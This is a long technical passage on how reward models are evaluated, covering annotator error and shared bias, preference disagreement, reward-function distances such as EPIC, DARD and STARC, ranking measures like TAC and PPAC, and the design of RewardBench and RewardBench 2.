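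The error rate also changes with the answers being judged, so a rate measured on one policy's answers may be badly wrong for the next policy's. In the programming experiment, the same evaluators were wrong about 31.3% of programs written before training and 45.7% of programs written after it. The correction multiplies chance errors by about 2.7 at the first rate and by nearly 12 at the second. On the reading task with the task-specific reward model, the rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, so after training the evaluators would have done better by reversing every judgement.

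### When the test annotators share the bias

The correction fails completely if the reward model makes the same mistakes as the test labels. Suppose the training and test annotators all choose the wrong answer on the same 20% of pairs, perhaps because the wrong answer is longer. A reward model that copies them perfectly scores 100%, though it is right on only 80% of pairs.

If an evaluator somehow knew that 20% of the labels were wrong, the correction would give the copying model an impossible accuracy of (1 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 133%, so the evaluator would know something was wrong. But an evaluator who estimated the error rate e from how often annotators agree would find that they always agree, conclude that e = 0, and report an accuracy of 100%.

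In a less extreme case, even an evaluator who knows e would see no sign that the correction has failed. Suppose that annotators label 80 out of every 100 pairs correctly. The reward model is right on 60 of those 80 and copies the annotators' mistake on 10 of the other 20. It is therefore right on 70 pairs and also matches the labels on 70, but the correction raises its score to 83%.

High agreement is weak evidence of accuracy unless the annotators tend to make different mistakes. In *TaP*, language models used as annotators agreed on more than 90% of pairs. Each would be wrong only about 5% of the time if their errors were independent, but they may make the same mistakes, just as a gold reward model and its proxy may.

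A small sample of expert labels is enough to reveal a shared bias, provided the experts don't have it too. If the original annotators were wrong on 20% of pairs, experts who relabel 200 randomly chosen pairs should find about 40 mistakes, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 6 percentage points. The evaluator can then compare the reward model's accuracy on the original labels with its accuracy on the corrected ones. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends distinguishing between these two accuracies in machine-learning benchmarks generally. It also notes that the true gap between them may be larger than the one it measured, because it corrected only the errors that a program had flagged and people could verify.

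### Pooling votes

Asking several annotators about each pair reduces random errors. If each is independently wrong 25% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 16% of the time, the majority of five 10%, and the majority of nine 5%. A perfect reward model would score 75% against a single annotator and 95% against the majority of nine.

Pooling has a similar, though smaller, effect on real data. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with three people who classified the same texts. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Comparing the models with the three people's majority vote instead of with each person separately raised α by 0.08 on average. The models' outputs were the same in both comparisons, so the gain came entirely from the change of reference.

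Majority voting makes labels less accurate when most annotators favor the wrong answer. If each has a 60% chance of preferring a padded answer to a better short one, a single label is wrong 60% of the time, but the majority of nine is wrong 73% of the time, and nothing in the vote reveals the error. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that evaluating classifiers by majority vote always returns a plausible number, even when the method's assumptions are false. The paper proposes a method that assumes errors are independent and can return impossible values, much like the 133% above, when they aren't.

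Researchers can also average the scores of several reward models, which is cheaper than using human annotators. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, changing only the order of the training examples. In about 25% of the training pairs, the rejected answer had a higher average score than the chosen one. In one of these pairs, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice.

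To check whether such labels were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly supported the original label, but on only 16.4% of the 500 where they most strongly opposed it. The reward models evidently found many labeling errors. However, all ten models were trained on the same labels, so a bias shared by the annotators would have led all of them to support the wrong answer.

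### When annotators disagree for good reason

So far, a minority vote has counted as a mistake, but it may instead reflect a difference in taste. Agreement would be 62.5% if annotators were wrong a quarter of the time, or if nobody made a mistake and every pair divided people 75 to 25 because of their tastes. In the second case, correcting the score for errors would make no sense, because there would be no single right label to recover.

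An evaluator could distinguish the two cases by showing the same pairs to the same people after a few weeks. People would repeat their earlier choices only 62.5% of the time if random slips caused the disagreement, but nearly always if differences in taste did. A stable bias would also make people repeat their choices, so this test can rule out only random error.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreements between annotators in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair of answers, and in the full set of annotations for HelpSteer2, where three to five did. Annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even with pairs that had only ties and slight preferences set aside. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so a reward model tested on it faces fewer contested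 choices than it would in use.

The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded every likely cause of disagreement. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For instance, one person might want a short reply to a question about gold and silver necklaces, while another might want a list of considerations. Errors in the answers were a factor in only 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. Other causes included unclear prompts, formatting and the decision to refuse a request. These percentages depend on the researchers' judgments about why other people disagreed, and the researchers agreed with each other only moderately well.

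If most contested choices come down to taste, a good reward model should give the two answers similar scores. But Zhang and colleagues found that the score gaps on contested pairs resembled those on pairs where people agreed, whether they trained the models on majority votes or on every individual label. A policy trained on such scores would learn to favor the answer one group prefers as strongly as if everyone agreed.

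Pairwise accuracy does not reveal this fault. The researchers also measured how well each reward model detected contested pairs, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. They compared a standard Bradley-Terry model with one that predicts an average and a spread for each answer's score. On MultiPref, the two had almost the same accuracy, 66.3% and 66.4%, but their detection scores were 0.458 and 0.615. The second model is better than guessing at detecting contested pairs, but still far from reliable.

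Zhang and colleagues recommend excluding contested pairs from general evaluations that use a language model as the judge. They found that such a judge declared a winner in 74% of contested pairs, about as often as in pairs on which people agreed. Excluding contested pairs avoids penalising a chatbot for a reasonable choice, such as asking the user to clarify an unclear request. But users will still make unclear requests, so the evaluator also needs a separate measure for contested pairs.

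One possible ground truth is the share of people who prefer each answer. If 60% prefer the first answer, the reward model should give it about a 0.6 probability of being preferred. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) takes such shares from four public datasets with several judgements per pair and uses them as training labels. Evaluators could use the same shares for testing.

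In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model against an estimate of these shares. For each of 150 pairs of answers, they asked three annotators to guess how many people out of ten would prefer each one. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and the average guess was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer, such as the capital of France, and 0.57 for prompts with several, such as the best season of the year.

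Part of this difference arises because more of the prompts with several good answers came from datasets the reward model had not trained on. Within the datasets it had trained on, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69. The reference is also indirect. It relies on three people's guesses about ten others, and those guesses may all be wrong in the same direction. A panel of ten real users would give a better estimate, but even if their preferences were recorded perfectly, a six-to-four split would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

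## How can two reward functions be compared without training a policy?

Mean squared error, the average squared difference between two sets of scores, can be a badly misleading way to compare r̂ with a reference for r*, such as a programmed reward or a gold reward model. Suppose three answers to a prompt have true rewards of (0, 1, 2). A reward model that scores them (5, 7, 9) has a mean squared error of 36.7, even though its scores are just the true rewards doubled, plus 5, and lead to the same choices. A reward model that scores them (0, 2, 1) puts the wrong answer on top but has an error of only 0.67.

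*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case in which two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders, even though the squared error between them can be arbitrarily small. The two functions are made by multiplying any reward function by a tiny number ε and, separately, by −ε.

A useful distance should therefore ignore any change to a reward function that doesn't affect which policies are better. Most research on such distances concerns games and robotics, where an agent acts many times in a row and these changes are harder to spot.

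### Potential-based shaping

In a task with many steps, a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a reward for each transition, in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every earlier step.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can add a particular kind of bonus without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the new reward is:

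R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A corridor with three places, A, B and the goal, illustrates potential-based shaping. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal, where it then stays, and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9. If B is given a potential of 5 and the other places 0, the step from A to B earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of 0, and the step from B to the goal earns −4 instead of 1. The return from A to the goal is still 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9, even though the reward for reaching the goal is now negative. Stopping at B doesn't help the agent, because it loses 0.5 for each step it stays there, and the discounted losses eventually cancel the 4.5.

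The same happens with any potentials, because each state's potential enters the sum once when the agent arrives and leaves it again at the next step. After T steps, shaping has added this to the return:

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The first term shrinks toward zero as the run continues, and the policy doesn't control where the run starts. Designers use shaping to make training easier, so two equivalent rewards may still train policies at different speeds.

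Gleave and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if shaping and a positive scale factor λ turn one into the other:

R_B = λR_A + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Equivalent rewards have the same best policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, whatever effects the actions have. Adding any term that doesn't preserve this equivalence would change the best policies for some reward in some environment.

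Adding a constant c to the reward at every step also gives an equivalent reward, since setting every potential to c/(γ − 1) has this effect. Runs never end here, so the agent keeps collecting the constant after it reaches the goal. In the earlier example, runs ended at the goal, so a robot that gained a constant bonus per step did best by never reaching it.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues turned this definition into a distance, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. To compute it, an evaluator first canonicalises both reward functions, which means putting them into a standard form without shaping:

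C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is the average over a random action A and two independently drawn random states, S and S′. Averaging R(s, A, S′) gives the average reward for leaving s. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by 5, it also lowers this average by 5, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The term with s′ removes the potential of the next state in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

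In the corridor, the step from A to B was worth 0 before shaping and 4.5 after. With all three places equally likely, its canonical value is −0.23 in both cases. The step from B to the goal was worth 1 before shaping and −4 after, and its canonical value is 0.47 in both cases.

The evaluator then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. It takes this over a coverage distribution, the collection of transitions on which the evaluator chooses to compare them. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so this removes λ. Finally, the correlation becomes a distance:

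D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at 0.71, and exactly opposed ones at 1.

The square root makes EPIC satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance between two reward functions is at most the sum of their distances to a third. If a gold reward model is within 0.05 of r*, and r̂ is within 0.10 of the gold model, then r̂ is within 0.15 of r*. Gleave and colleagues suggest building such a gold model once when the ground truth is expensive to query. Establishing the 0.05 bound still requires some access to r*.

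A small EPIC distance also limits regret, measured here as the return lost by following the best policy for R_B instead of the best policy for R_A:

regret ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

‖R_A‖₂ measures the typical size of the rewards, and K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the two best policies do. At every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given transition must be at most K times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution. If a best policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution doesn't include, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, but a version for continuous tasks exists.

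The bound is very loose. If γ is 0.99, the typical reward has size 1, and K is 1, its smallest possible value, then the regret is at most 1,600 times the distance. But if all rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so regret can never exceed 200. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below 0.125, which requires a correlation above about 0.97.

EPIC's strength is that it applies to environments the evaluator has never tried. Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions on a small grid with a cliff. If the agent never slips, both have the same best route, so a policy test might treat them as equivalent. EPIC gives a distance of 0.27 between them because, if the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour away from the edge worthwhile.

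### Does the EPIC distance predict how policies do?

The main experiment used the maze task in which some learned rewards had good generators, but new policies trained on those rewards performed poorly. A programmed labeller with access to the ground truth supplied all the training data. The researchers measured each reward's distance from the ground truth on transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They then trained policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and compared the policies' returns, where values nearer zero are better.

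| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
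| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, those with a large EPIC distance from the ground truth trained poor policies in both mazes. Smaller differences in distance were less informative. In the new maze, for example, the reward learned from comparisons trained a better policy than the ground truth did. The experiment tested only two good and two bad learned rewards, so it supports using EPIC to reject bad rewards more than to choose among good ones.

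Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat the method. Mirage equals the ground truth except near one spot behind the wall, where the agent earns more than at the real goal. Random moves seldom reach that spot and the expert never goes near it, so Mirage scores very well on both sets of transitions. The mixture exposes the flaw because the expert often gets around the wall, and random moves can then stray from the goal to that spot. An evaluator who didn't know about the spot would have no reason to trust the mixture over the other two.

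### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it uses rewards for jumps from any state to any other. In the corridor, the average for leaving A includes a jump straight to the goal, which no agent can make. A programmed reward function gives a sensible value for that jump, but a learned one has had no training on anything like it. Wulfe and colleagues point out that its value is likely to be arbitrary, as it would be for a home robot that teleports across a room.

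Errors on impossible transitions also affect the canonical values of transitions that do occur. Suppose a learned reward matches the true reward everywhere in the corridor, except that it gives the impossible jump from A to the goal a reward of 10 instead of 1. The canonical value of the ordinary step from A to B then changes from −0.23 to −4.13.

Their remedy, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of how the environment responds to actions:

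C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ one it could reach from s′. The shaping terms still cancel, and the correlation and conversion are the same as in EPIC. The last term can still pair states that no single action connects, because S″ follows from s′ and not from S′. However, S′ and S″ are usually close together.

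Wulfe and colleagues compared the distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and Reacher, a simulated robot arm. In each task, one reward function was correct on possible transitions and gave random noise on impossible ones. The distances in the table use transitions from random actions. Higher returns are better.

| Task | Reward function | EPIC | DARD | Return |
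|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from reward values | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Noise on impossible transitions | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Learned from reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

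In Reacher, EPIC rates the reward learned from comparisons as closer to the true reward, although the policy trained on it earned less than half as much. To check whether impossible transitions caused this mismatch, the researchers trained another reward on randomly paired states, which include the kind of transitions EPIC uses. The EPIC distance fell to 0.014 in Bouncing Balls and 0.027 in Reacher.

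DARD ranks the reward functions correctly in both tasks, but the size of the distance is hard to interpret. A distance of 0.110 in Bouncing Balls corresponds to a slightly worse policy, while 0.064 in Reacher corresponds to a very bad one.

DARD also needs an environment that won't change much after the evaluation, and nearby states must differ in reward. If every available action leads to almost the same reward, as in a robot task with very short time steps, DARD mostly compares noise. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in the maze that Gleave and colleagues had used, so neither distance is better for every task.

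### STARC metrics and bounds in both directions

Once the environment is fixed, some changes besides shaping and scaling are also harmless. Suppose a button opens the left or the right door with equal probability. One reward function gives 2 for the left door and 0 for the right, and another gives 1 for either. No policy can influence which door opens, so every policy has the same average return under both. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward among the possible next states without changing the average. The two reward functions would stop being equivalent if the button were rewired to open only the right door, because pressing it would then give 0 under the first and 1 under the second.

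Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics are a family of distances that are zero in exactly these cases. A STARC metric canonicalises each reward function, divides it by its overall size, and measures how far apart the results are. One way to canonicalise, called VAL, is:

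c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

V(s) is the expected return from state s under a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and the average is over the states that action a can lead to. The result measures how much better action a is in s than what the fixed policy does on average. The evaluator doesn't train this policy, but does have to estimate V for each reward function.

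To state the guarantee, let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's average return under R₁ and R₂, and let range₁ be the gap between the highest and lowest values of J₁. For any two policies such that R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · range₁ · d(R₁, R₂)

Suppose R₁ is the true reward r* and R₂ is the reward model r̂. If a developer replaces one policy with another because r̂ rates it higher, the resulting loss under r* can't exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between them. The theorem covers any such replacement, including small improvements during training, whereas EPIC's original bound covers only optimal policies.

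A matching lower bound holds for at least one pair of policies that meets the same condition:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · range₁ · d(R₁, R₂)

U and L are positive constants, so a large distance means that r̂ would reward some harmful change, though a particular training run might never make that change.

Gleave and colleagues noted that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well, so the choice of reward doesn't matter. This objection doesn't apply to STARC because its distance is computed for one environment, and would be zero in this one.

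EPIC gives no lower bound on how much return a policy could lose, and its upper bound depends on the size of the rewards instead of the range of returns. When large rewards cancel out over a run, a policy could therefore get the lowest possible return and still be within the bound. DARD has no proven upper bound. It can also be positive when two rewards differ only on impossible transitions, which it was meant to avoid. The proof of this uses three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does.

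Skalse and colleagues tested how well distances between reward functions track regret, using 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of VAL that measures size and distance the same way as EPIC and DARD.

"STARC: A General Framework For Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" describes STARC metrics as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between rewards, since any other distance that gives both upper and lower bounds on regret must agree with them up to constant factors. Those factors matter in practice, because two STARC metrics can disagree about which of two reward models is closer to the true reward. Changing how a metric measures size and distance raised its correlation with regret from 0.856 to 0.873.

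Estimating the distance from samples adds a further error. In Reacher, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped version of it, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, but the correct distance for the shaped version is 0, and nobody could tell from 0.90 alone that it was equivalent to the true reward.

### One prompt, then many

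A chatbot that answers a prompt once makes a single choice, so there are no later states for reward shaping to act on. Two sets of scores then rank all policies the same way if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Subtracting the average score removes the constant and correlation removes the scale, so the evaluator can use EPIC's last two steps directly.

The true rewards (0, 1, 2) become (−1, 0, 1) after subtracting their average. The scores (5, 7, 9) become (−2, 0, 2), which correlate perfectly with them, so the distance is 0. The scores (0, 2, 1) become (−1, 1, 0), and:

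ρ = (1 + 0 + 0) / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

D = √((1 − 0.5) / 2) = 0.5

This reverses the verdict of mean squared error.

The scores (1, 0, 2) are also at distance 0.5, although they swap only the two worst answers, so best-of-n still picks the best answer if it is in the sample. The distance is the same for both swaps because it takes account of every change of policy that doesn't lower the average score. Under (1, 0, 2), an even mix of the middle and best answers scores 1 on average, the same as always giving the worst answer. A developer who relied on these scores could therefore replace the mix with the worst answer and lose 1.5 of the 2 points of true reward available. Under (0, 2, 1), replacing the best answer with an even mix of the other two leads to the same loss.

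Distance also reflects errors that pairwise accuracy misses. The scores (0, 1.9, 2) rank all three answers correctly, so their accuracy is 100%, but their distance is 0.24. They rate the middle answer far above a coin toss between the best and worst answers, when the two are truly worth the same.

With many prompts, each prompt can have its own offset, because the policy doesn't choose which prompt it gets, just as an agent doesn't choose its starting state. An evaluator who pools the scores without removing these offsets can go wrong in either direction:

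| True rewards, prompts 1 and 2 | Model's scores, prompts 1 and 2 | Distance, pooled | Distance after centring each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2), (10, 11, 12) | 0.65 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 2), (10, 11, 12) | (2, 1, 0), (12, 11, 10) | 0.16 | 1 |

The model in the bottom row ranks the answers to both prompts backwards, yet it looks much better than the perfect model above it. Gleave and colleagues found the same fault in a simpler distance that correlates the total returns of runs. When the starting state varied, the distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56.

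Whether to use one scale for all prompts or a separate scale for each depends on how the developer will use the scores. Suppose the true rewards are (0, 1, 2) for both prompts and the model gives (0, 1, 2) for the first and (0, 10, 20) for the second. Computed separately for each prompt, the distance is 0, and best-of-n sampling always picks the best response in the sample. Computed over both prompts after centring, the distance is 0.34, because the model's rewards for the second prompt are ten times too large. This error matters if the developer trains a policy with a KL penalty, because it has the same effect as making the penalty ten times weaker on the second prompt.

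The evaluator also has to choose which answers to use when computing the distance. The example used three to keep the arithmetic easy, but a language model can write an endless number, and a distance computed on a sample of them can miss a reward function like Mirage just as easily as it did in the maze.

### Comparing with rankings instead of rewards

All these distances need numerical values for r*, or for something that stands in for it. People can more easily say which of two runs they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC), which compares a person's preferences with the order of returns under the reward function. A trajectory is one run of behaviour. TAC uses a standard statistic for agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

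TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Without ties, TAC is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 85% becomes a TAC of 0.70. It therefore has the same weaknesses as pairwise accuracy, including that it depends on which pairs are chosen and doesn't measure the size of gaps.

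Asking people to compare gambles can partly recover the sizes of the gaps between returns, which a simple ranking leaves out. In the paper's driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes otherwise averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person who would rather stay parked disagrees with the reward on one of the six pairs that these four options form, which gives a TAC of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With the other returns unchanged, the reward would match that person on all six pairs only if the crash had a return below −90. Comparing single trips would not have revealed the disagreement, because the person and the reward rank those in the same order.

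Shaping leaves TAC unchanged only if the trajectories in a pair start from the same state, or from the same distribution of starting states. For a chatbot, this means comparing answers to the same prompt.

The two tests of TAC with people each involved 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners. In the 2025 study, participants chose between finished reward functions, and seeing the TAC made them 41% more successful at choosing one that trained a good policy. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked participants to set the eight weights of a Lunar Lander reward function to match an expert's preferences. Five participants saw only the returns for each pair of clips, and six also saw the TAC. Policies trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad 20% of the time in the group without the TAC and 63% in the group with it.

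The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were very small. The standard error in the group without TAC was 20 points, as it would be if one participant's reward always worked and the other four never did. The study gives some evidence that TAC helps people design rewards, but it doesn't establish how closely a given TAC value predicts a policy's performance.

The same paper turns TAC into a training loss by replacing the count of agreements with a smooth function of the difference in returns. In three simulated tasks, reward models trained this way did as well as or better than those trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A developer who trains on this loss should compute TAC on pairs not used in training.

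If the true reward is known, it can supply the rankings in place of a person. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) evaluated learned rewards for tasks such as insulin dosing on 500 trajectories with the same starting state. They collected these trajectories while training a policy on the true reward. Such trajectories range from clumsy to skilled behaviour, but probably include little of what an agent would do when pursuing a faulty reward.

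### What PPAC assumes instead of a ground truth

Wang and colleagues argue that pairs are too coarse to separate good reward models from fairly good ones. Their policy preference alignment coefficient (PPAC) ranks a series of policies, and they say it needs neither a ground-truth reward nor reinforcement learning. It takes as input pairs of trajectories from the same starting state, one preferred and one rejected.

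The method first trains a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories. From the preferred ones, it estimates Q(s, a), the return that an expert could expect after taking action a in state s. It then shifts the imitating policy step by step towards actions with a higher Q, and keeps K policies along the way:

π₁ (rejected behaviour) ≺ π₂ ≺ … ≺ π_K (preferred behaviour)

PPAC uses a series of policies, each of which should be better than the one before. The evaluator runs all of them from each starting state, scores the runs with r̂, and checks whether r̂ ranks the policies in the same order. PPAC is the average rank correlation, from −1 to 1. It does involve training policies, but the evaluator can reuse the same series for every reward model.

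Wang and colleagues avoid needing the true reward, r*, by assuming that all the preferred trajectories come from a single policy and that this policy is optimal under r*. They consider this plausible because the preferred trajectories are usually the best examples of good behaviour that a developer has.

For ordinary preference data, the assumption is very strong. An annotator who picks the better of two bad answers hasn't identified the best answer. If the annotators favour padding, the series runs from concise policies to padded ones, and a reward model that rewards only length gets a perfect score. PPAC therefore avoids needing the unknown r* only by assuming that h makes no systematic mistakes.

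There is a problem even if the preferred behaviour really is optimal. The proof that each policy improves on the last requires the expert's exact Q. By definition, Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s′) is the average Q of the actions that the expert takes in s′. Anyone who knew Q, the expert's policy and how the environment works could subtract the second term and obtain the true reward. Wang and colleagues say that demonstrations do not determine the reward exactly, so demonstrations cannot determine Q exactly either. Demonstrations show that the expert's action is best, but not how the other actions compare. If the estimated Q of a disastrous action is just below that of the best one, a policy in the middle of the series may take the disastrous action often and be worse than the policy the series started from.

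The experiments were not a hard test of these assumptions. The researchers trained a policy on the true reward, used it to produce the preferred trajectories, and took the rejected ones from an earlier stage of the same training. They then evaluated five reward functions designed to range from good to bad. The table shows the results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, alongside the estimated STARC distances.

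| Reward function | STARC distance | TAC | PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Ground truth with shaping | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Random | 1.89 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

PPAC ranks the rewards in the intended order, as it did in a grid task. TAC doesn't separate the top four, but every pair compared a skilled policy with a mediocre one, so even a flawed reward could get them all right. Harder pairs might have separated them. The STARC estimate puts the reward with a small unwanted bonus closer to the true reward than the shaped reward, even though the shaped reward should be at distance 0. Sampling error has again distorted a measure that is exact in theory.

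Wang and colleagues treat a high PPAC as necessary but not sufficient for a good reward model, because PPAC covers only behaviour like that in the data. Suppose the rejected trajectories show someone driving through a town at 120 km/h and the preferred ones show 100 km/h. A reward that peaks at 100 km/h and one that peaks at 50 km/h would both get a perfect score.

| Metric | Required inputs besides r̂ | Differences that don't affect it | Guarantee |
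|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Reference reward; sample of transitions | Positive scale, shaping | Upper bound on the regret of the best policy, if the sample covers what the best policies do |
| DARD | Reference reward; sample of transitions; model of the environment | Positive scale, shaping | No proven bound on regret |
| STARC | Reference reward; access to the environment | Positive scale, shaping, S′-redistribution | Upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret in that environment, if computed exactly |
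| TAC | Human or other rankings of pairs of trajectories | Any change that keeps the order of those pairs, including shaping if they start alike | No bound on regret |
| PPAC | Preferred and rejected trajectories; ability to run policies | Positive scale, shaping | No bound on regret; the policies are in the right order if the preferred behaviour is optimal and its Q is exact |

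## What do accuracy benchmarks for language reward models measure?

The distances between reward functions compare r̂ with a numerical reference, which nobody has for most of the prompts people give a chatbot. Benchmarks for language reward models therefore test only how a reward model ranks answers. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and one or more rejected answers. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets the item right if the chosen answer scores highest. Its accuracy is the share of items it gets right.

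Some judges produce no scores, but their accuracy can still be compared with that of an ordinary reward model. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such judge, a language model that consults checklists and answer keys, or runs code, and then names the best of several answers.

An evaluator would also gain little by computing a distance from pairs of answers. If centring removes each prompt's offset and rescaling removes its scale, only the order of the two answers is left. The correlation is then 1 if r̂ orders the answers correctly and −1 if it doesn't. The distance is therefore 0 or 1, and its average over many prompts is the error rate.

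### The first RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Earlier evaluations reused test sets of annotators' choices, where disagreement between annotators kept accuracy below about 60–70%. RewardBench relied mainly on 2,985 pairs of answers with a clear reason to prefer one. Some pairs matched a strong language model's answer with a weak model's, and others matched working code with a buggy version. In most safety pairs, the chosen answer was a refusal and the rejected one was harmful. The overall score also included the older test sets, with half the weight of the other categories.

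Guessing scores 50%, and the best reward model in the paper scored 89.0%. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists a later model, INF-ORM, at 95.0%. Scores that high left little room to tell good reward models apart.

### How RewardBench 2 works

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, collected with their consent. The answers come from 20 language models or from people. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one chosen answer and three rejected ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

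| Domain | Items | What the reward model has to recognise | How the researchers established the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors | Two language models had to agree; the researchers checked a sample |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | An answer that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checked the constraint |
| Math | 183 | A correct solution | Majority vote among sampled solutions, then a manual check of every item |
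| Safety | 450 | An answer that refuses or complies as it should | GPT-4o applied written rules, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | An answer to the question the user asked | Rejected answers respond to altered prompts; the researchers checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Any correct answer, when there are several | The researchers wrote the items with AI help and checked them by hand |

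Each domain needed its own precautions. For example, if a prompt forbids the letter u, an answer that avoids it may be worse in other ways, and it isn't obvious whether a poor answer that obeys the constraint is better than a good one that doesn't. The researchers therefore took all four answers to such a prompt from the same language model, to keep their general quality similar.

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. One Ties item therefore counts nearly five times as much as one Focus item.

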